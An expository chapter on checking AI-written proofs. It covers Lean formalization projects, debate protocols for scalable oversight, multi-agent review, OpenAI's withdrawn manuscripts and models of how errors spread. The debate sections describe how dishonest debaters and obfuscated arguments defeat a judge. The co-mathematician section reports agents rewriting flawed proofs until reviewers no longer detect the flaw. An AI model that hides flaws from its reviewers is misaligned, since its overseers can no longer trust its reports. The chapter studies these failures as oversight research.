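In FormaTheoria, the system that Nie and colleagues built, agents may not start proving a theorem until its statement has passed a review. One agent reads a definition or theorem in a book or paper and writes it in Lean. A program then checks that the project compiles and that the agent has not altered any earlier statement. Next, a reviewing agent compares the Lean version with the source. It starts afresh each time, without access to earlier reviews or to the first agent's reasoning, and uses a checklist of common mistakes, including these:

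- Part of the conclusion has moved into the assumptions.
- A condition is missing, including one that the source only implies.
- "For some" has become "for every", or the reverse.
- A Mathlib definition means something slightly different from the source's term.

If the reviewer rejects the statement, the first agent receives the reviewer's objections and tries again. Another agent periodically adds recurring mistakes to the checklist. In one part of the project, the reviewers rejected the first translations of 11 of 14 sections, and all 14 passed within four rounds.

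Nie and colleagues also tested the review on ten randomly chosen definitions and theorems, and judged the final translations by hand:

| Kind of review | Faithful translations | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 10 | 23 million |
| Accept or reject, without reasons | 7 of 10 | 36 million |
| Reasons for each rejection | 9 of 10 | 64 million |
| Reasons and an improved checklist | 10 of 10 | 60 million |

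Ten items are too few to distinguish the last two versions, but the results suggest that a rejection is more useful when it comes with reasons. The review more than doubled the cost.

A translation can also be faithful to a source that is wrong. In Bertram Huppert's textbook on finite groups, one theorem has a factor in the wrong condition. The agents found counterexamples while trying to prove the theorem and referred the problem to people, who corrected the statement. In another book, a lemma omits the condition that a certain number is odd. The condition holds where the author uses the lemma, so an agent could work out what he had meant and restore it. In such cases the intended statement differs from the printed one, and the project needs a record of the change.

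Independently written sources can also define the same term differently. In one book on a proof, a definition requires every subgroup of a certain kind to have a property, while in another book on the same proof, it requires only that at least one such subgroup has it. The definitions are equivalent only because of a further theorem, so an agent had to prove a lemma connecting them before it could combine results from the two books.

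The project had produced more than 994,000 lines of Lean after about seven months. They include the Feit–Thompson theorem, which rules out non-abelian simple groups with an odd number of elements, and reach the later Bender–Suzuki theorem. Much of the classification remains to be formalized, including Aschbacher and Smith's long proof of the quasithin case.

### Ninety reviewed statements for the Poincaré conjecture

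The Poincaré conjecture concerns three-dimensional spaces that are finite in extent and have no boundary. If every loop in such a space can shrink to a point, the space has the same topology as the three-sphere, the analogue of an ordinary sphere one dimension higher. Grigori Perelman proved the conjecture in three preprints in 2002 and 2003. Zhang, Delaval and colleagues (2026) report a complete proof in Lean in *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture*.

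Three AI engineers with mathematical training ran the agents, alongside mathematicians and Lean experts. They began in May 2026 by formalizing background material from books, and agents wrote about 500,000 lines of code. Progress was slow, and mathematicians reviewed the code only after agents had written it, when it was hard to change direction. In September, the team started again with 90 milestones following a 2007 book by John Morgan and Gang Tian, each with a Lean statement and the definitions it needed.

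GPT-6 Astra wrote the milestone statements. It and Claude Fable 5.1 reviewed them several times, and mathematicians reviewed the final theorem and the central milestones before or during the work on the proofs. Reviewers first compared each written statement with the source and with what later milestones needed from it. They then examined the statement after Lean had filled in the details that the code leaves implicit, to check for unintended assumptions. An agent that had trouble with an approved statement could report the problem but could not change the statement.

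The team describes three examples of what the mathematicians contributed:

- For milestone 22, they restricted one estimate to three dimensions, which was all that later steps needed. They kept a related result general because its proof worked its way up through the dimensions.
- Milestone 28 was stuck because the available theorem applied only to complete spaces. They identified a missing local argument, and agents could then work on it as a separate task.
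- Milestones 64 and 65, on comparing and deforming families of curves, lacked an assumption. Two loops can wind around a circle equally often without a ring-shaped surface joining them, so the mathematicians required later steps to supply that surface.

Only the third example is an error in a statement. The first is a choice about how much to prove, and the second is a gap in the proof. The team does not report how many of the 90 statements needed correction, so the error rate is unknown.

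GPT-6 Astra also did most of the proving, while Fable 5.1 checked agreement with the sources and helped when a proof was stuck. The main phase took slightly more than two weeks and cost about $25,000 in AI subscriptions and rented servers. Zhang, Delaval and colleagues attribute the improvement over the first attempt largely to the reviewed milestones. But by September the team also had a finished plan, several months' experience and probably stronger models than in May, so it is hard to tell how much the review helped.

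The result is about 2.8 million lines long, after the team removed 400,000 that the final theorem didn't use. To know what it proves, a reader needs only a short file that relies on Mathlib alone. It states two theorems. The first applies to any space M that meets these conditions:

| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `T2Space M` and `SecondCountableTopology M` | M is not one of certain pathological spaces |
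| `ChartedSpace (EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 3)) M` | Near every point, M looks like ordinary three-dimensional space |
| `CompactSpace M` | M is compact, which is the precise version of "finite in extent" |
| `SimplyConnectedSpace M` | M is in one piece, and every loop in it can shrink to a point |

The conclusion, `Nonempty (M ≃ₜ ThreeSphere)`, means that M and the three-sphere have the same topology. The file defines the three-sphere as the points at distance 1 from the origin in four-dimensional space. The second theorem also assumes that M is smooth and concludes that a smooth transformation turns M into the three-sphere. Comparator confirmed that the project proves both statements, and nanoda accepted the proofs.

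This check does not cover the project's other results. About half of the code is background theory that other mathematicians might want to use, according to an estimate by GPT-6 Astra. Zhang, Delaval and colleagues list several of these results, including a well-known theorem comparing volumes in curved spaces, but warn that listing a result does not mean that anyone has validated it. They plan to turn the code into a maintained library, which will require them to review its definitions and statements.

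## Checking arguments that no machine can check

Comparator could check the Poincaré proof because all of it was in Lean, but most technical arguments are not. Many are proofs in ordinary language, and an engineering argument also depends on facts about the world. For example, someone might argue that a pump won't overheat because its motor gives off at most 2 kilowatts of heat and the cooling system removes 3. A program can confirm that 3 is more than 2, but somebody has to judge whether the measurements were accurate and whether they would still hold in a hot summer.

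A group of agents can split an argument that no machine can check into subclaims, just as it would split a theorem. But each check is a judgement that can be wrong, and good judgements of the subclaims may not produce a good judgement of the whole argument.

### Judging one step at a time

Factored cognition is the idea that many people or AI systems can do a complex piece of thinking together even if each sees only a small part of it. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested this with human judges and claims about film reviews.

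In each trial, an expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was probably false, using subclaims supported by short quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine the argument.

Each judge saw only one step. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was. At least four people judged each step, and the group accepted the main claim only if every step passed. For comparison, Ought also showed judges the claim alone, or the claim with quotations but no subclaims.

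| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

When the group judged the steps separately, it rejected nearly all the false claims but also more than half of the true ones. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so a rule had to combine their estimates. Ought chose the best rule for each row after seeing the data, which makes even this result somewhat flattering. The rule for the last row rejected a claim if roughly the lowest estimate for any step was below 23%, which came close to giving every judge a veto. With two other rules, the group judged 59% and 55% of the claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have been correct for 51% of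 them.

Ought also examined the nine false claims that one of these other rules accepted. In eight cases, the judges overlooked that necessary evidence was missing, and in eight the individual steps were still too complicated. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. Quotations in which a reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats" seemed to support it, but the reviewer meant immature adults. This was clear from details in different parts of the review, such as a mention that one character was a college graduate, so no short quotation could have corrected the impression.

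The opposite mistake occurred for a similar reason. A review can make clear that a film is good by describing its scenes for a paragraph, without a single sentence of approval. A reader understands this at once, but the expert who has to support the claim with short quotations has little to quote.

### Knowledge that does not divide

Ought expected larger trees to help, since they leave room for more evidence and simpler steps. But some knowledge may not divide into steps. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) distinguishes learning by step-by-step reasoning from learning by generalising from many examples. An experienced mechanic, for instance, may be right to trust a feeling that an engine sounds wrong without being able to write an argument for it. Barnes and Christiano believe experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they can defend with steps a layperson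 could check.

The objection is weaker for arguments whose parts depend on little information from each other, as in Polymath 8. In a film review, by contrast, the meaning of one sentence can depend on any of the others. Before dividing an argument among judges, a group can therefore estimate how much each judge would need to know about the other parts. If each judge would need to know most of them, one reader should probably judge the whole argument.

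### Following only the disputed claim

Factored evaluation also requires many judgements, because somebody has to check every step. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to avoid this, in which two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. One system answers and splits its argument into subclaims, and its opponent picks one to dispute. The first system then splits that subclaim, and they continue until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to decide.

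In a debate, the judge reads only one path through the argument. If each claim splits into two and every branch has the same length, an argument with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) claims at the bottom takes 20 rounds. Factored evaluation with four judges for each bottom claim would need more than four million judgements, while a debate needs about 20 choices by the opponent and one decision by the judge.

The path is informative if the opponent can identify false subclaims. When the main claim is false and the split is valid, at least one of its two subclaims is false. An opponent who picks a false subclaim at every split ends at a false claim that the judge can recognise. When the main claim is true and its defender has used only true subclaims, every path ends at a true claim, so a dishonest opponent cannot reach a false one.

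*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate between two AI systems might help a person check a large change to a computer program. The reviewing system objects that a certain function returns a wrong value. The system that wrote the code goes through the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a call to an outside library. They disagree about what the library does, and the documentation turns out to describe a different version from the one in use. A person can check which version is in use without reading the rest of the code.

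Barnes and Christiano tried debate with people in all the roles, mostly on physics questions. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules in response:

- Debaters avoided giving precise answers, so each had to state explicit claims and objections.
- They made true claims with a misleading implication, so the opponent could dispute whether the claims supported the conclusion.
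- They changed what an ambiguous statement meant later in the debate. Under the new rules, a saved copy of the debater answers questions about the statement without knowing which part of the argument came under dispute.
- They kept returning to the same question, so continuing a debate now costs a debater a small part of its score.

These rules dealt with evasion and ambiguity, but they did not help against a long argument with a well-hidden mistake.

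### Flaws that neither side can find

An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither debater can find the flaw. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false, and so that the argument has a flaw, but can only guess where it is.

Numbers provide a simple example. For any odd prime p, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime. This calculation doesn't reveal a factor, however. A dishonest debater who insists that 91 is prime can split the claim into two:

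1. No number from 2 to 5 divides 91.
2. No number from 6 to 9 divides 91.

This is a valid split, because a number that isn't prime has a factor larger than 1 and no larger than its square root, which is about 9.5 for 91. The opponent knows that at least one of the subclaims is false, but the remainder of 64 doesn't show which. Because 91 is small, the opponent can try the candidates and find 7. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. A similar test quickly shows that it isn't prime, but the opponent can only guess which range contains a factor. If an argument has a million claims at the bottom and one of them is false, an opponent who guesses at each of 20 splits has about one chance in a million of reaching it.

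Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that require searching for factors. They worry that people could construct similar arguments for all the physics questions in their study, with no obvious sign of dishonesty.

The debater chooses a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, assumes it is true, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the debater has made ten such assumptions independently, the chance that all ten are true is about 1 in 1,024. A false answer is easy to defend from several false assumptions, and the debater doesn't know which ones are false either.

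Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano show two honest arguments about physics that each had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree written out. Many of these claims could each have undermined the conclusion if wrong, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to decide correctly. In a dishonest argument, nearly every claim a judge checks is also correct. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would reveal a flaw in a wrong one. The argument therefore has to be short, or so robust that only many separate flaws could make it wrong.

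Even an honest agent can create much the same problem if it makes a mistake in a long informal proof without noticing. A reviewing agent may suspect the conclusion without being able to find the faulty step.

### Writing the argument out in full

In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which removes the repeated splitting. A debater must write out the complete argument in steps a person could judge, and its opponent points to a step it considers wrong. An honest debater can always win with a reasonable amount of computation. The false argument about RSA-2048 fails because nobody could write out a separate check for every possible factor.

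The guarantee applies only when a complete argument of manageable length exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the author of a large program would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. In ordinary debate, the author explains only the parts that the opponent disputes. Doubly-efficient debate also doesn't help when a model can find an answer quickly by a shortcut but can justify it to people only through an enormous number of steps.

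### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Prover-estimator debate keeps the splitting but no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. One system, the prover, answers a question and splits its argument. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. A debate goes roughly like this:

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives the probability that the claim in question is true.
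2. The prover states whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If they imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover gains points when the difference is in the direction it predicted and loses points when it is in the other direction.
4. The prover chooses one of the subclaims, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
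5. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. The prover can earn many points only by choosing a subclaim for which that estimate is badly wrong, and it has no way to identify one. The subclaim it chooses is most likely true, in which case the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. After another split of the same kind, the error would most likely be at most one percentage point.

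Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about the prover's expected reward. In both, d is the number of successive splits from the top of the argument to the bottom, and ρ (rho) measures how sensitive a claim is to errors in its subclaims. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the claim is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

```
Honest prover:  reward ≥ 1 / ρᵈ⁺¹
Any prover:     reward ≤ (share of correct answers) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η
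```

The first line holds against every estimator, for almost all questions. It assumes that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up and that ρ is a valid limit for every split. The second line holds on average over many questions, for an estimator that uses somewhat more computation than the prover. The small margin η shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. The second result doesn't need the assumptions of the first, so a prover gains nothing from an obfuscated argument even if its splits are extremely sensitive. If those assumptions fail, an honest prover may also lose.

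The value of ρ makes a large practical difference, because training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates before the rewards clearly favour honesty. The table applies this to two arguments that split 20 times:

| Each claim rests on | ρ | Claims at the bottom | Debates needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two subclaims, both necessary | 2 | 1 million | 1 million |
| Three true subclaims, any two of which are enough | 1.5 | 3.5 billion | 3,300 |

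Every step of a proof has to be right, so prover-estimator debate saves little work compared with checking them all. It saves a lot of work when several independent pieces of evidence support each claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support, where mistakes in a few studies wouldn't change the majority. They suggest that a future system might require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use this kind of debate for the rest.

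The results also have practical limits. The computation the estimator needs grows at least eightfold with each additional subclaim in a split, so every split has to be small. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but its procedure for building one requires knowing the right answers, so in practice training would have to produce one. The results don't correct for judges who systematically make the same mistake.

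An earlier version of the paper defined sensitivity in a way that caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the six authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version has the new definition. The paper is theoretical and leaves tests of prover-estimator debate with language models for later work. For debate in general, Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 that gave some signs that debate leads to more accurate judgements. Most of these experiments used language models as both debaters and judges.

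### Language models as graders

Many groups of agents use a simpler arrangement, in which one model writes a proof and others grade it. A grader's usefulness depends heavily on its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong proofs that it accepts. Suppose agents submit 1,000 informal proofs, of which 100 are correct, and a grader accepts 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. It accepts 90 correct proofs and 45 wrong ones, so a third of the accepted proofs are wrong, even though the grader rarely makes a mistake. Harder problems usually produce a smaller share of correct proofs, so if the grader's error rates stay the same, a larger share of the proofs it accepts will be wrong.

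This rate is hard to measure for research mathematics because someone has to know which proofs are wrong. OpenAI ran a model on the ten research problems of the First Proof challenge in February 2026, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness is hard to establish for such problems without expert review. In *AI co-mathematician*, Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) mention a benchmark for finding mistakes in competition proofs but say they knew of nothing similar for research proofs. A grader may do worse on research proofs than its results on competition problems suggest, because research arguments are longer and cite theorems that the grader has to look up.

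### Google's AI co-mathematician

Zheng and colleagues describe a system that Google built for mathematicians working on open problems. It writes all its proofs in ordinary language. The user discusses the problem with a project coordinator, an agent that proposes a research question and a list of goals. Once the user approves these, the coordinator sets up parallel workstreams, each with its own coordinating agent. These agents can start others to search the literature, write code or look for a proof, and they all share a file system.

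Each workstream must write a report, with margin notes that explain where its claims come from. Several reviewing agents check the logic, references and computational results, and the report is finished only when all of them approve it. The reviewers stay the same from one round to the next. If the workstream can't satisfy them, its coordinator can report the problem, and the user sees a warning that the report may contain unresolved errors. The system also keeps records of failed attempts.

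Marc Lackenby, one of the first mathematicians to use the system, gave it a problem about describing finite groups. A description consists of generators and relations. For the hours on a clock, the generator is a step of one hour, and the relation is that twelve steps lead back to the start. Removing the relation makes the group infinite, because the steps never lead back to the start. The problem was to determine whether every finite group has a description in which removing any single relation makes the group infinite.

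The system started one workstream to prove this and another to disprove it. An agent searching for counterexamples found two descriptions without the property, but this didn't settle the question because the same group can have other descriptions. One of the reviewers then noticed a method that might prove the statement, and the workstream changed direction. A reviewer also found a gap in the resulting proof. When Lackenby read the rejected proof, he thought its strategy was very clever and realised he knew how to fill the gap. The system wrote up the complete proof, and Lackenby generalised it. A final AI review found two minor issues.

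In this case, the reviewers found a mistake and also contributed an idea. It helped that the system showed Lackenby a proof it had marked as wrong, because deleting the proof would have lost the strategy too. Zheng and colleagues chose this case as one of a few to present, and they acknowledge that other users found the system less effective.

They also had Epoch AI, a research organisation, test the system on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. It solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on. Newer models have since scored much higher on a corrected version of the benchmark. The system had no limit on how much text it could generate, so some of the improvement probably came from more computation. FrontierMath checks only the final answer, so the score doesn't show how often the reviewers approved a faulty proof.

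Zheng and colleagues report two ways the reviews go wrong. In the first, an agent that can't repair a flawed argument keeps rewriting it until the reviewers no longer detect the flaw. They say this "false consensus" is relatively rare but produces arguments that people also find hard to untangle. Requiring every reviewer to approve doesn't prevent it, because the agent can keep revising until they all do.

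In the second, the agents never agree. The author revises, a reviewer objects again, and after many rounds the argument contains more and more invented reasoning. Users call this a "death spiral" and have learned to trust a workstream less when they see one. Limiting the number of rounds would stop a death spiral and somewhat reduce false consensus, since the author would have fewer chances to hide a flaw, but it would also leave some sound proofs unfinished.

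Other systems add a formal check where they can. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) combines an agent that writes proofs in ordinary language with another that proves results in Lean, and reports solving ten open problems in two months. When the second agent can formalize a result and the Lean statement is faithful to it, this protects against false consensus. Results that depend on theory missing from Mathlib still need readers to check them.

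### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written. They cover 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. Each result took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

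OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many of the results and warned that those without one might contain errors. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers. OpenAI revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims, hypotheses and a citation.

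OpenAI says its own audit found the sign error, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. Either way, OpenAI had not found the error before publication.

By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to the project's repository, and Infobae still counted three withdrawals. Andrew Sutherland, who had worked on narrow patterns in Polymath 8, expected most results to be right or repairable, but thought some proofs without a Lean version would contain errors, possibly serious ones. The number of withdrawals is a poor estimate of how many manuscripts are wrong, because experts may not yet have read most of them closely.

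OpenAI's list of abstracts alone runs to about 40 pages. If the 42% also applies to the manuscripts, about 420 of them still lack a Lean proof. If an expert needs one week for each, checking them all once would take more than eight years of full-time work. Zheng and colleagues warned in May that a system can write a 20-page proof attempt in minutes, while an expert may need days to check it.

Few people are qualified to check any given manuscript. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant, only one of which had been verified in Lean. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. This would have let experts start with results whose proofs they didn't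 have to check, and given the company more time to find errors in the rest.

The way these texts are written can make them harder to check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them "AI slop", though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other mathematicians better than he was used to. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. The same mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known results and got the answer that it was "a serious hallucination". This is one answer from one model, and nobody has shown that the result is wrong, so a reader who can't check the proof still can't tell whether it is correct.

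A Lean proof would remove much of this work, but mathematicians would still have to check the formal statement and decide whether the result is new and important. Scientific American reports that experts who read a nearly 250-page paper that OpenAI released in August found that two of its most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean cannot detect a missing citation, so finding one requires a reader who knows the earlier papers.

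## How errors spread through dependent claims

The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related papers. In a longer argument, an error can affect thousands of claims, and each additional step is another chance to make a mistake.

Suppose an argument needs n steps, and each step is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Each step is right with probability 1 − e, so the probability that all of them are right is:

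```
(1 − e)ⁿ
```

The August 2026 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses 29,511 theorems. If a proof of that length were written in ordinary language and each theorem had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, about 30 would be wrong on average, and the chance of no errors would be roughly one in seven trillion. If each theorem had a one in a million chance of being wrong, the chance of no errors would be about 97%.

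Now add a checker that catches a share d of the errors, and suppose the authors repair each one correctly. The error rate per step falls to e(1 − d). If the authors make one error in 1,000 theorems, this gives:

| Share of errors caught, d | Error rate afterwards | Expected number of wrong theorems | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 30 | Practically zero |
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 5% |
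| 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.9% | 1 in a million | 0.03 | 97% |

A reviewer who finds nine errors out of ten would be a great help with a short paper, but would leave this proof with only a 5% chance of being right. An argument is likely to be right only if the expected number of errors left in it is well below one, so an argument ten times as long needs a checker that misses errors at a tenth of the rate.

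The formula assumes that every step is necessary, so it is too pessimistic for an argument that supports its claims in more than one way. If two independent arguments support a claim and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. A theorem can also be true when its proof is wrong or incomplete, as with the classification of finite simple groups before 2004.

### Voting on each step

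A group can have several agents produce an answer independently and compare the results, instead of checking a single answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that does this at every step, requesting answers until one has k more votes than any other.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, and each vote is right with probability p. The right answer then wins with this probability:

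```
1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)
```

To see why, we can pair each sequence of votes in which the right answer wins with the sequence in which every vote is reversed. If the right answer wins by a + k votes to a, the original sequence has probability pᵃ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ᵃ and the reversed one has probability pᵃ(1 − p)ᵃ⁺ᵏ. In every such pair, the original is therefore (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the reversed sequence, and the formula follows from this ratio.

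For a model that is right 99% of the time, a small change in k makes a large difference over a million steps:

| Required lead, k | Average votes per step | Expected wrong decisions in a million steps | Chance that all million are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 2.0 | 102 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1 | 36% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 0.01 | 99% |

Meyerson and colleagues show that the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Increasing the lead by one vote makes a wrong decision 99 times less likely, so a task 99 times as long needs only about one more vote per step.

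This works only if the steps are small. If one agent had to make 1,000 decisions before the vote, it would get them all right only about 0.004% of the time, so the group would need an enormous number of attempts to produce even two matching correct answers.

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models working alone had usually managed five or six disks and almost never more.

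MAKER gave each move to a separate agent running GPT-4.1 mini, a small model by 2025 standards. The agent received the current position, the previous move and a strategy that works for any even number of disks. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which went to the next agent. The model made roughly one error per 1,000 moves in normal answers. With k = 3, the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

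The system also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. This reduced repeated errors on the same step more than it reduced the average error rate. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. Both were wrong much more often when Meyerson and colleagues accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding them removed some of these cases, but one step still needed 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason.

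### Why voting works less well for proofs

Given the strategy, every position in the puzzle has one correct next move, so the system can count votes by looking for identical answers. The same is true of arithmetic. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that computed MD5, a standard code for identifying files, through 196 dependent calculations. Another copy of the model made three fresh attempts at each calculation, and a vote among them decided the result. The typical mistake was to subtract the wrong multiple of 2³², which the other two attempts could outvote.

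Two correct proofs of a lemma, by contrast, rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could decide which answers are equivalent, but the model could be wrong too. They also distinguish carrying out a plan from finding one, and mainly tested whether agents could carry one out. In preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, agents also voted on how to split up the task, and Meyerson and colleagues call the results promising. But someone looking for a new proof doesn't have a strategy that determines the next step.

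A group could still vote on whether a lemma is true, a question with only two possible answers, but voting helps only when the right answer is more common than the wrong one. If agents are right 40% of the time, a vote that continues until one answer leads by k = 3 votes gives the right answer only 23% of the time, and k = 4 reduces this to about 16%. One such step among a million easy ones would make the whole task likely to fail.

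Voting is unreliable when agents are usually wrong, but with Lean, one correct proof is enough. If agents answer a yes-or-no question correctly one time in five, voting until one answer leads by three votes (k = 3) gives the right answer less than 2% of the time. If each attempt at a Lean proof also succeeds one time in five, 16 independent attempts are very likely to produce a proof.

### When errors die out

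All these formulas describe a fixed list of steps. In a running project, people or agents add new claims on top of old ones and discover some errors only later. Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues (2022), in *Is This Correct?*, study a simple model of this process, with scientific publications and software libraries in mind. Claims enter one at a time, according to these rules:

1. A new claim builds on one existing claim. The chance of choosing a claim is proportional to one plus the number of accepted claims that build directly on it, so a claim with four of these is five times as likely a choice as a claim with none.
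2. With probability ε (epsilon), the reasoning in the new claim is wrong.
3. With probability p, the author of the new claim checks what it rests on, following the links back for up to k steps.
4. If the author finds a wrong claim, or one already marked as false, they mark the whole path from there to the new claim as false. Nobody builds on marked claims again.

In this example, A is wrong and the reasoning in all the other claims is valid:

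```
A (wrong) ──> B ──> D ──> E (new)
     └──────> C
```

If the author of E checks three steps back, they reach A and mark A, B, D and E as false. If they check only two steps back, they stop at B and find nothing wrong. Even the three-step check leaves C unmarked, although C also depends on A, so others may keep building on C until someone checks that branch.

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues first consider a body of knowledge that begins with one wrong claim and adds only valid reasoning to it:

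| Chance of a check, p | Steps back, k | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 6/7 (86%) | 5 or more | Authors eventually mark every claim as false |
| At most 1/4 | Any number from 2 | False claims can survive forever |
| Anything below 1 | 2 | False claims can survive forever |

It is not yet known what happens between 1/4 and 6/7 with deeper checks. The values 5 and 6/7 come from the proof method, so less checking may be enough. The proof assigns each undetected false claim a weight that doubles with every link between the claim and the top of its false branch, and increases with the number of claims built on it. With enough checking, the total weight falls on average with each added claim, and it can settle only at zero.

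Deep checks also limit the damage when they are too rare to remove every error. With p = 1/4, checks that go back 26 steps or more keep the largest undetected false branch to roughly the number of claims raised to the power 0.55. For a million claims, this is about 2,000, multiplied by an unspecified constant.

Even if new errors keep appearing, enough checking eventually removes each one, as long as the error rate is below 100%. At any moment, the expected share of undetected false claims is at most a constant times ε(1 − p), the rate at which authors add errors without checking. The paper itself went through a small version of this process, and its acknowledgements thank readers who found mistakes in earlier versions, including several in the proofs.

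Most claims in mathematics depend on more than one other claim. *Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes* (Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues, 2023) models such claims, and also allows other rules for choosing what to build on and a small share of claims added by an adversary. In this model, checks that are frequent and deep enough still remove all errors. If a check sometimes misses an error it reaches, checking more often can make up for it.

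If authors check less often than they make errors, so that p is smaller than ε, errors can survive however far back each check goes. When every claim builds on at least three others, frequent checks can remove an error by going back only two steps, probably because a check can then reach the error by more than one route. Two steps are never enough when each claim builds on only one other.

Proving that more checking never makes things worse is hard, because a successful check removes claims and so changes what later authors build on. Brandenberger and colleagues proved it for the case where each claim has one parent and the process starts from a single wrong claim. For claims with several parents, they have only simulations that support it.

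A group proving one theorem needs a stronger guarantee than these results provide. Suppose 1% of new claims are wrong and authors check 90% of the time. Among 30,000 claims, about 30 would be both wrong and unchecked when added. Later authors might find these errors, but only if they build on those claims, and nobody builds on the final theorem while the group is still proving it. The group therefore has to check the whole proof at the end, as Anthropic did with its Fermat proof.

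### Copies with the same blind spots

Brandenberger and colleagues assume that each check misses an error independently of the others. This assumption often fails, both for copies of one language model and for different models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. On another set of questions, most with ten options, the same comparison across 349 models found 42% agreement, compared with 13% by chance.

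Some of this agreement must come from the questions, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others and would also attract people answering independently. But models from the same company agreed more than others, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using a newer or better model as the reviewer may therefore not make its errors more independent. Kim and colleagues also found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, because the judges accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves.

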